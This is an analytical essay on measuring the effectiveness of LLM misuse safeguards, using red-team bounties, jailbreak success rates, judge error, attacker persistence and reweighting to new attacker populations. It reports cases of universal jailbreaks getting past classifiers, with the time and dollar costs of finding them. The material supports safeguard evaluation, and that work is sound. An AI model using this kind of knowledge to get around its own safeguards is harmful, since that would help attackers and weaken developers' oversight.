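# Whether measured safeguard effectiveness carries over when the people attempting misuse change

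## What is measured when a safeguard is tested

Misuse safeguards are measures that keep users of an AI system from getting harmful help from it, such as help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that build large language models test these safeguards, often by paying people to try to defeat them, and publish the results as the share of attacks blocked or the hours of effort without a breach. A safeguard's effectiveness is how much it lowers the success of misuse attempts, meaning sustained efforts to get the system's help in causing serious harm. Most people who make real misuse attempts did not take part in the tests, so the published figure may not hold for them, and it is often hard to tell whether it does.

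### A bounty and a public demo

*Constitutional Classifiers*, published by the AI company Anthropic in February 2025, describes a safeguard built from classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise harmful text. One classifier checks what the user sends, another checks what the main model writes, and either can stop the exchange. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that got all ten answered, but nobody found one. It also tested a later version with 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

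Then Anthropic opened a demo to the public for a week. None of the 339 participants got through all eight of its questions in the first five days. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a technique that worked on all eight.

The public demo may have attracted better attackers than the bounty programme, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The demo covered only chemical weapons, participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer counted, and Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day. The company had also changed its classifiers since the prototype so that they refused fewer harmless requests.

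The difference could also be due to chance. If everyone in both tests had the same 1-in-339 chance of finding a universal technique, a group of 183 would find none about 58% of the time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, gives a central estimate of 4,720 hours for the bounty effort, and the demo took about 3,700 hours to produce one success. Based on hours, then, the bounty would have found none about 28% of the time. By either calculation, finding none in the bounty and one in the demo is not strong evidence that the attackers differed.

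### The layers that an attempt meets

Classifiers are one layer among several. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of AI developers, reports that its members typically stack several measures and do not rely on any single one. The layers that matter most for misuse do quite different things to an attempt:

- Refusal training shapes the model itself, so that it declines harmful requests. An attempter who gets a refusal loses a few seconds and can try again.
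- Input and output classifiers check the conversation from outside the model. They can catch a request that the model would have answered, or cut off an answer partway.
- Account bans work over a longer period. The developer looks for users who keep setting off the classifiers and closes their accounts, which costs those users time and perhaps money before they can resume.
- Identity checks make users show who they are before they get access. This puts off people who want to stay anonymous and makes it harder to come back after a ban.
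- Access by tier reserves the most dangerous capabilities, or the loosest blocking, for users whom the developer has vetted.

Refusal training and classifiers change the chance that a given request succeeds, while bans, identity checks and access tiers mostly change who can make requests and how many they can make. The percentage of attacks blocked therefore measures only part of the defence. For example, a bounty programme gives its testers access, so its results don't show how well identity checks work.

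Sharma and colleagues measured how much some of the layers add by replaying a random tenth of the queries from their bounty. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered that to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. They suspect the 16% figure is low because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so that even a fully compliant model no longer gave the dangerous answer.

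The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguard layers both individually and together. Testing one layer alone can locate a weak component, and testing them together can expose failures that appear only when the layers interact. The bounty programme found one such failure, an implementation error that let testers receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged the text.

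### What goes into the numbers

A red team is a group of people or programs that a developer engages to test its safeguards by attacking them. The attempter population is everyone who makes misuse attempts in a given period, described by their number, skill, resources, persistence and methods. A red team stands in for that population but is usually not drawn from it. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, whom they chose for available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". The last criterion is sensible, but it excludes the people the safeguard is meant to stop. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Experienced testers probably know more about defeating safeguards than most would-be poisoners do, but they have less reason to continue once they have earned their payout. Sharma and colleagues describe the cohort as only "a subset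 of potential adversaries".

The most common summary of a red-team exercise is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that obtain the harmful output under a stated scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of some quantity in a wider population, as a statistician treats survival in a drug trial. Three choices determine that quantity: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. Rates based on different choices may not be comparable.

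The number of tries alone can affect the measured success rate more than any other factor. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 160 prompts on an older open model, counting a prompt as successful if any of 50 tries worked, and 83% succeeded. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and prompts with one try each. The number of tries probably explains most of the gap, but not all of it, because the two experiments used different judges and may have used different settings.

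The judge, usually another language model, adds errors of its own. In one worked example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. The problem gets worse when successes are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 100 will report a rate of about 1% for a system that never fails, twice the 0.5% that Sharma and colleagues found for their full set of classifiers.

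Effectiveness can be relative (a percentage reduction) or absolute (successes prevented), and the two measures can diverge when the attacks change. On the replayed bounty queries, the classifiers cut the success rate from 14% to 0.5%, a relative reduction of 96% and an absolute reduction of 13.5 percentage points. On the machine-generated prompts, they cut it from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of 95% and an absolute reduction of about 82 points. The absolute reduction was thus six times as large on the generated prompts, although the relative reduction was nearly the same. This is one pair of results from one company, with different classifiers and scoring in each, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Part of the absolute gap also arises because Anthropic kept only generated prompts that worked on a model with no safety training.

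None of these rates means much without the false-positive rate, which is how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests, because a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The prototype in the bounty had a clean record, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it could not have been shipped as a product. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a successor that flags 0.05% of traffic. The false-positive rate also depends on the population. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than in general use.

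Anthropic's tests looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that unlock most or all blocked requests and that others can reuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in late 2025 that it had found one in every system it had examined. However, it also reported that the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

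Tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks because of uplift, the increase in an attempter's chance of causing harm that comes from using the AI system. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gains much only if the system answers nearly every question correctly and in detail, because a non-expert cannot spot a wrong answer. They illustrate this with a process of many steps in which the attempter has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure they took from their most successful tester. Over ten independent steps, the chance of a detailed answer every time is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This calculation is weak because it assumes the steps are independent. They are not independent for someone who has a universal jailbreak, since whatever works at the first step will probably work at the rest.

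### The UK principles

The AI Security Institute set out how a safeguard test should be organised in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which it published in February 2025 along with a template for developers. A companion post, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, breaks the process into five steps:

1. State the requirement that the safeguards must meet, such as preventing users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. The statement should also name the threat actors and any assumptions.
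2. Write down the safeguards plan. It can include system safeguards, which stop people who have access from obtaining harmful behaviour; access safeguards, which keep threat actors out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, from red-teaming, fixed sets of attacks or automated testing, and involve third parties in collecting or checking it.
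4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

Readers can't judge a safeguard's measured effectiveness without knowing which threat actors it is meant to stop. A safeguard that 4.4% of attempts get past might be excellent against curious teenagers but worthless against a funded group that can make thousands of attempts. If the developer also states its assumptions, such as that attempters act alone and do not share techniques, later readers can check whether they are still true.

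Safeguards are reassessed because a correct result can go out of date. The AI Security Institute gives the example of new jailbreaks developing after release. Its later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, adds that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will also grow. The post acknowledges that the earlier advice did not settle which metric to use or what value would be good enough. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, offers one way to fill this gap by feeding red-team estimates of evasion effort into a quantitative model of uplift.

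### Mix, number and methods

A test result depends on the safeguard, the people attempting misuse and the methods used, so a change in any of them can change the result. A result transfers if it holds, within a stated margin, for a different population of people attempting misuse. The question is when a measured benefit transfers and how much it can change. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why two rates may not be comparable, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that their diagnosis is qualitative and does not estimate the size of the gap.

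The expected number of successes against a safeguard is N × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …), where N is the number of attempters, w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of different types among them (such as novices and trained chemists), and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that an attempter of each type succeeds. A different mix of attempters changes the w terms, a different number changes N, and different methods change the p terms.

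Cunningham and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a change in the mix of testers. Bounty testers sent 569,000 queries to one of their systems and found five serious vulnerabilities, none of which got the system to answer every target question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers from outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The safeguard was the same, but the testers were different, and so to some extent were their methods, because the experts brought the tools.

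The same paper shows that a safeguard's measured effectiveness can fall when attack methods change. In a later test of the earlier design, which had one classifier on inputs and one on outputs, testers found four jailbreaks that answered every target question with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The original bounty on that design had produced none in thousands of hours. New methods account for only part of the drop, because the later build was also tuned to refuse far less harmless traffic than the prototype, which refused 44% of it.

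If the number of attempters, N, doubles and everything else stays fixed, successes double and the safeguard's relative effectiveness is unchanged. This doesn't hold when attempters share what they find, because a larger population is more likely to include someone who discovers a universal jailbreak. Once that person publishes it, the chance of success rises for everyone who can follow instructions.

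## How the mix of attackers changes the measured benefit

To measure a safeguard's benefit, a tester needs two success rates for each type of attempter, one without the safeguard and one with it. Say that type k makes up a share wₖ of the population, succeeds at rate bₖ without the safeguard and succeeds at rate sₖ with it. Adding up over all the types gives:

- Relative reduction = 1 − Σwₖsₖ / Σwₖbₖ
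- Absolute reduction = Σwₖ(bₖ − sₖ)

Suppose a safeguard cuts novices' success rate from 10% to 1% and skilled attackers' from 40% to 30% (these numbers are invented). In the table below, only the mix of attackers changes.

| Novices in the population | Success without the safeguard | Success with it | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 90% | 9 points |
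| 95% | 11.5% | 2.45% | 79% | 9.05 points |
| 60% | 22% | 12.6% | 43% | 9.4 points |
| 0% | 40% | 30% | 25% | 10 points |

When the share of novices falls from 95% to 60%, the relative reduction falls from 79% to 43%, while the absolute reduction hardly changes. The relative reduction is an average of the reductions for novices (90%) and skilled attackers (25%), weighted by each group's share of the successes that would occur without safeguards. Skilled attackers would account for 17% of those successes when they make up 5% of the population, and 73% when they make up 40%.

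Neither measure gives the number of attempts that still succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, the safeguard prevents about 90 successes when novices make up 95% of the population and 94 when they make up 60%. But about 25 attempts still succeed with 95% novices, compared with 126 with 60%. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguard prevents as many successes per attempt as before, even though the public faces five times as many harmful successes.

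A developer that knows the rates for each type of attacker but not the mix can still work out a range for the benefit. Here the relative reduction must lie between 25% and 90%, and the absolute reduction between 9 and 10 percentage points, provided there are no other types.

The shares and the success rates also have to use the same unit, such as people or queries. If 5% of attempters are skilled but each sends ten times as many queries as a novice, skilled attackers send about a third of all queries. A success rate per query then reflects a much more skilled mix than a head count does.

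### Relative or absolute

The absolute reduction transfers better in this example only because the safeguard lowers both types' success rates by nearly the same number of points. If it cut skilled attackers' success from 40% to 4% instead, the relative reduction would be 90% in every mix, and the absolute reduction would rise from about 10 points when 95% of attackers are novices to about 20 when 60% are.

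Medical statisticians have argued for decades about which measure of a treatment's effect to use. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the choice with data on drugs for high blood pressure. Without treatment, about 1.5% of mild-risk patients and 20% of moderate-risk patients have a stroke within five years. The drugs cut the risk by 40% in both groups, which prevents one stroke for every 167 mild-risk patients treated and one for every 13 at moderate risk. A doctor can apply the 40% to either group, but the average absolute reduction of 4.5 percentage points is too high for mild-risk patients and too low for moderate-risk patients.

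Still, Colnet and colleagues conclude that the absolute difference is in general easier to carry over. Adjusting it for a new population requires knowing only the characteristics that change the size of that difference. Adjusting a ratio usually requires knowing every characteristic that predicts the outcome and differs between the populations. But a ratio that is the same in every group, as it was for the stroke patients, needs no adjustment.

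How a safeguard works gives some idea of which case to expect. If human reviewers stopped a random half of all conversations, they would halve every attacker type's success rate, so the relative reduction would be the same in any mix. If skilled people can get past a classifier more easily than novices can, its relative reduction depends on the mix. Its absolute reduction might be similar across types, but I can see no general reason to expect this.

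A safeguard also has less benefit against people who can do serious harm without AI, because it can at most return them to the success rate they would have without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports expert estimates for one class of attackers at the stage where intruders who already control a network do their damage. These attackers' baseline success rate was 80%, so AI could add at most 20 percentage points for a safeguard to remove. The experts expected AI to add only a little of that, because offline backups and a good incident response matter more at that stage than the attacker's skill. A safeguard that works very well on novices would therefore have little benefit against a population with many such attackers.

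A developer can avoid choosing between the two measures by publishing both success rates for each type of attacker. Readers can then calculate either reduction, and the number of attempts that still succeed, for whatever mix of attackers they think likely.

### Rare misuse and false flags

A deployed classifier also processes requests from people with no harmful purpose, who vastly outnumber the people attempting misuse. Suppose it catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, it catches 99 of the 100 malicious requests in a million and wrongly flags about 1,000 benign ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. If 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, it catches 990 and wrongly flags about 999, so about 50% of its flags are correct.

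The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the sensible response to a flag differs. If each request came from a different user, a developer that closed accounts after one flag would ban about ten innocent users for every malicious one in the first case, and about one innocent user for every malicious one in the second. The total number of flags is also a poor guide to the amount of misuse, because malicious requests rose tenfold between the two cases while flags rose only from about 1,100 to about 2,000.

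A lower false-positive rate makes each flag more likely to be correct, but most flags can still be wrong when misuse is rare. The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues reported flags 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 100 of the million are malicious, at most 100 of the 500 flags, or one in five, can be correct.

These calculations treat the 99% and the 0.1% as fixed properties of the classifier, but experience with medical tests suggests that they would also change with the population. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off. A test therefore looks better in a study with few such people. In one of their simulations, the share of sick people that a test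 caught and the share of healthy people that it cleared both varied by about 30% as the disease became more or less common.

In a hypothetical example, one study of a test for bacterial infection compares 40 infected patients from a hospital clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients. It reports that the test detects 97% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 97% of uninfected patients. In a study of the same test in the general population, those figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients are infected, a positive result is correct 78% of the time using the hospital figures, but only 50% of the time using the general-population figures.

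The effect appears in some real data, but not all. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and how accurate the test appeared. They also cite an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 for patients with lower blood pressure and by 3.8 for the others. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of stomach infections, reports that the share of cases a test catches depends on how severe those cases are. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes an extreme example, a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms.

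A developer can easily repeat the hospital study's mistake by testing a classifier only on blatantly harmful requests and plainly innocent ones. Real traffic also includes chemistry students, whose questions resemble harmful ones, and people attempting misuse who disguise their requests as routine work. If the classifier caught 90% of malicious requests in that traffic instead of 99%, and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless ones instead of 0.1%, then at 1 malicious request in 10,000 only about 3% of flagged requests would be malicious. The problem may be worse than in medical testing, because infections don't deliberately disguise themselves.

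### Reweighting a test to a new population

When only the mix of attackers has changed, a tester may be able to correct for it without running a new test. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) starts with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, averaging the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution, gives the estimate for New York.

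The same calculation works for a red team. If 95% of the testers were novices but only 60% of real attempters are, the guarded success rate in the new population is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30%, or 12.6%, compared with 2.45% in the test. Reweighting the unguarded rates in the same way then gives both measures of benefit.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers tend to list threats to applying results from one population to another but seldom state the assumptions that would justify doing so. For a safeguard test, the main assumption is that the safeguard has the same effect within each type of attacker. For example, skilled attackers outside the test must succeed as often as skilled testers did, both with the safeguard and without it. This assumption could easily be wrong, since paid testers and criminals with the same training have different reasons to persist.

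Every type of attacker in the new population must also have been present in the test, because reweighting the results cannot account for people who were absent. Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2010), in *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results*, likewise require that everyone in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. They examined whether the results of a behaviour programme tried in 37 Maryland primary schools might hold across the state. A red team resembles its target population less than those schools resembled theirs. *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest* distinguishes cases where the trial participants belong to the target population from cases where the two groups do not overlap at all. Safeguard tests are mostly of the second kind.

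Finally, the tester must be able to measure the types. Stuart and colleagues assume that no unmeasured characteristic affects both who joins the trial and how well the treatment works, and call this assumption "arguably the hardest to meet". Under this assumption, testers can still differ from attempters in ways that don't affect how well the safeguard works, such as, perhaps, the country they live in.

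Using a stand-in for the real type can give a badly wrong answer. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill. If New Yorkers differ in language skill only because they learn languages earlier, the treatment's effect is the same in both cities and no reweighting is needed. If they differ because they are older, the effect can differ greatly. The data on language skill can look identical in both cases, so the tester has to know what caused the difference.

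Using computing degrees to measure skill could mislead a red team in the same way. Suppose a developer records only whether people have a degree, and that 5% of testers without a degree are skilled attackers, compared with 40% of real attempters without one. At the success rates in the earlier example, testers without degrees would succeed 2.45% of the time, and real attempters without degrees 12.6%. Reweighting by degree would not correct for this difference, because it assumes that people without degrees succeed at the same rate in both groups.

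A different problem arises when the safeguard itself changes a characteristic of the people attempting misuse. For example, a good safeguard may reduce the number of hours they spend before giving up. Pearl and Bareinboim show that simple reweighting fails for characteristics that the treatment (here, the safeguard) changes. The weights have to reflect how the characteristic is distributed in the new population once the treatment is in place.

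Deciding how many types to use is also hard. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang wants developers to specify these before an evaluation, as medical researchers write down their analysis plans before a trial. This would stop a developer from choosing whichever grouping makes its results look best. But even three levels for each of the six attributes would produce 729 types, more than the 183 active testers in Anthropic's bounty.

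Statisticians address this by combining many characteristics into one propensity score, here the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics would be in the trial. Stuart and colleagues use the gap between the average scores of participants and non-participants as a warning sign. Earlier work on such scores suggests that when the gap exceeds 0.25 standard deviations, the conclusions depend heavily on the statistical model.

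Computing the score requires data on the target population, and nobody has a register of people who attempt misuse. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* notes that researchers generally can't use weighting when they have only summary statistics, unless they know how common each combination of a few simple characteristics is. A developer without these data can assume a range of mixes and report the range of results. In the example, the guarded success rate falls from 12.6% to 2.45% as the share of novices rises from 60% to 95%.

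Even with a known mix, the estimate may depend on very few people. If a test had 200 testers, only 10 of them skilled, and 3 of those 10 got through, the 95% confidence interval for skilled attackers' success rate would run from about 7% to 65%. If skilled attackers make up 40% of the new population, the overall guarded success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 27%, even taking the novices' 1% as exact. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare kinds of patients. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control*, which reweights a trial to match patients in primary care, limits the weight of any one participant so that a few unusual people don't determine the result. This makes the estimate steadier, but the reweighted trial matches the target population less closely.

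### When attack success rates can be compared

Reweighting corrects for who attacked, but it does not help if the two attack success rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of such rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that it make sense to compare the underlying quantities. The second is measurement validity, which requires each reported rate to be a sound estimate of its quantity.

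Test prompts that are not harmful break the validity condition. Chouldechova and colleagues retested 160 prompts from an earlier study, whose researchers had meant them to violate AI companies' usage policies. With a single try and no attack technique, up to 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model, and 80% or more succeeded in some categories. But the prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

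Harmless prompts in a misuse test can hide most of a safeguard's benefit. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are harmless, the system answers all of them, and the test counts those answers as successful misuse. If a safeguard cuts the success rate on the harmful prompts from 5% to 0.5%, the overall measured rate falls only from 24% to 20.4%. That is a relative reduction of 15%, compared with 90% on the harmful prompts alone.

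Judge errors have a similar effect. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the novices' drop from 10% to 1% would be reported as a drop from 13.5% to 5.85%, so their relative reduction would look like 57% instead of 90%. For skilled attackers, the reduction would look like 22% instead of 25%. Reweighting these results for any new mix of attackers would carry over the distortion, which is far larger for novices.

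The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which the measured success rates against two models were 24% and 40% with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a language-model judge. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, and warn that researchers often can't repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless they logged the results in great detail.

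The main example for conceptual coherence also involves the number of tries. A study reported 89% success for its own attack method and 31% for an established one, but the 89% counted the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the 31% counted a single response.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested 100 prompts under many model settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most of them, but the rate for the best of 49 responses varied widely. This can happen because different mixes of prompts can produce the same 20% average. If 20 prompts always work and 80 never do, 49 tries still succeed on only 20% of the prompts, whereas if every prompt works a fifth of the time, 49 tries succeed on nearly all of them. Testers therefore can't use a single-try rate to predict how well persistent attackers will do unless they also know how the successes are spread across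 prompts.

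## How attackers' time and persistence change the benefit

How often attackers get past a safeguard depends heavily on how long they are willing to keep trying. This is central to Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, which estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds per year. People who start a harmful project often give up, and a safeguard that slows them down makes more of them quit before they succeed.

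### From evasion time to expected harm

The model covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. A novice's project counts as a misuse attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The model has these parts:

- a is the expected number of attempts in a year.
- D is the expected damage per successful attempt, for example in deaths or money.
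- f_T(t) is the distribution of the time that attempters will invest before they stop.
- p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days if no AI assistant is available.
- p_pre(t) is the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- p_post(t) is the same chance with a safeguarded assistant.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day to an unguarded assistant.
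- E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f_T and p_none, and they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. The expected harm in a year is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over everyone's different amounts of time. Using p_post in it gives the risk with the safeguarded assistant, and using p_none gives the risk with no assistant. The uplift is the first minus the second. (The paper's equation for the risk with no assistant prints p_pre by mistake. Read literally, it would make the uplift negative whenever the safeguards worked at all.)

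The evasion time enters through a second equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Someone who makes 3 requests a day needs 10 days to make 30. If getting those 30 past the safeguards takes another 15 days, their chance of success on day 25 is the same as it would have been on day 10 without safeguards. In this example, the safeguards delay the answers but don't make them worse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) provides some support for this, stating that AISI's jailbreaks extract answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

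To measure E(r), the developer gives each tester a set of harmful requests and plots the number fulfilled against the hours spent. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. The amount added comes from a second team that tries to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates them.

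Computer security researchers have long measured defences by how much time an attack takes. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, describes a 2006 method in which the time to complete each stage of an attack is random and depends on the attacker's skill and the target's known weaknesses. A later survey, *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), describes a method that gives a separate average time for each of three skill levels, whereas Clymer and colleagues model only novices.

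### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and p_none is zero, so every success is due to the assistant. Let p_pre(t) = 1 − e^(−0.01t), with t in days, so an attempter who has not yet succeeded has about a 1% chance of succeeding on each day of useful work. The time people invest is exponentially distributed with a mean of M days, so anyone still trying is equally likely to quit on any day. Each day of useful work also requires c days of evasion.

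Every attempt is then a race between succeeding and giving up. Success arrives at a rate of 0.01/(1 + c) per day and quitting at a rate of 1/M. The chance that success comes first is

0.01 / (0.01 + (1 + c)/M)

| Mean time invested (M) | Days of evasion per day of useful work (c) | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
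| 20 days | 4 | 16.7% | 3.8% | 77% | 12.8 points |
| 200 days | 4 | 66.7% | 28.6% | 57% | 38.1 points |
| 20 days | 0.5 | 16.7% | 11.8% | 29% | 4.9 points |
| 200 days | 0.5 | 66.7% | 57.1% | 14% | 9.5 points |

When attempters become ten times as persistent but no more skilled, the relative reduction in successes falls from 77% to 57%, but the absolute reduction triples because many more attempts would succeed without safeguards. Successes despite the safeguards also rise, from 38 to 286 per 1,000 attempts. If the persistent group is also skilled enough that evasion takes only half a day per day of useful work, the relative reduction is 14% and the absolute reduction is smaller than for the original group.

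The relative reduction in this example is c/(1 + c + 0.01M). With c = 4, it approaches 80% for people who give up almost at once and zero for people who never give up. Even if a red team measured c perfectly, the developer couldn't calculate the relative reduction without also knowing M. The absolute reduction peaks when attempters persist for a mean of about 224 days. It falls to 24 percentage points at a mean of 1,000 days, because by then most attempters succeed despite the safeguards.

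Half of the people in the 20-day group would quit within two weeks, so Clymer and colleagues would not count them as making an attempt. Excluding everyone who quits that early raises the success rates but barely changes the relative reductions with c = 4, which become 76% and 57%.

A more capable AI model has the same effect as more persistent attackers, because the formula depends on the daily chance of success only through its product with M. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test in which AI models with their safeguards disabled broke into a simulated company network. The median successful run took 42.6 hours for one OpenAI model and 15.4 hours for a newer one, which is 2.8 times as fast. If a whole misuse project sped up that much and c stayed at 4, people willing to try for an average of 20 days would succeed as often as people willing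 to try for an average of 55 days did before. The safeguards' relative reduction in success would fall only from 77% to 72%, but the share of people who succeeded despite them would rise from 3.8% to 10%. One simulated network is weak evidence about whole projects, but it suggests that an estimate of p_pre can go out of date quickly.

Real populations contain a mix of these groups. Suppose 90% of attempters have a mean of 20 days and c = 4, and 10% have a mean of 200 days and c = 0.5. The safeguards cut overall success from 21.7% to 9.2%, and the persistent, skilled tenth accounts for 62% of the remaining successes. If a tenth were persistent and a tenth were skilled, but the two traits were unrelated, the success rate with safeguards would be 7.3%. The uplift model takes persistence from experts and evasion time from the red team, and its equations don't link the two, so it would give 7.3%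 even if the people who try hardest were also the best at evasion. That link seems likely to me among people who are serious about misuse.

### Costs that attackers pay once

The example assumes that evasion time grows in proportion to useful work. This assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, which may take a long time to find but very little time to reuse. E(r) is then roughly a fixed number of days, k, however many requests follow. With the same exponential distribution, the safeguards stop only the people who quit during those k days, and the relative reduction is 1 − e^(−k/M).

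The time experts have recently needed to get past safeguards is short compared with a two-week attempt. In AISI's tests of biological misuse safeguards, this time rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness to over 7 hours when its red team had to develop a new attack. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in 2026 the same team got past the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

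AISI expects novices to take "far longer" than its experts. If they took ten times as long as the 7-hour test, they would need ten working days. A one-off delay of that length would cut success by 39% among people who spend an average of 20 days, but by only 5% among people who spend an average of 200. The absolute reduction would also fall, from 6.6 percentage points to 3.3, whereas it tripled when the delay recurred.

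Whether a measured benefit transfers to more persistent attackers depends a lot on whether they have to keep working to get around the safeguards. Bans can force them to repeat that work, and so can fixes for the jailbreaks they find. The hypothetical developer in the paper by Clymer and colleagues updates its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks, so an attacker who finds one might get only a few answers before having to look for another. If the fixes are slow or miss most jailbreaks, finding one is closer to a one-time effort.

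### What the red team can measure

Predicting the success of people who spend 200 days trying requires knowing E(r) for a large number of requests, but few testers work for that long. Clymer and colleagues extrapolate from shorter efforts, which they acknowledge is difficult. They recommend testing continuously and letting some testers spend months on the search.

If a tester stops after 40 hours without succeeding, the evasion time is more than 40 hours. Recording it as 40 would make the safeguards look weaker than they are, and leaving the tester out would probably make them look weaker still. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, accounts for failed attempts using survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. For each number of attack strategies s, it estimates the probability that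 none of the first s strategies has worked. The estimates stop at the largest number of strategies tried. They also count strategies instead of hours, so a developer would need to know how quickly attackers can try strategies before using the estimates in the uplift model.

Another approach is to measure the cost of evasion in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four companies' models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their organisation's press release,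 *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost for those two models above $14,200.

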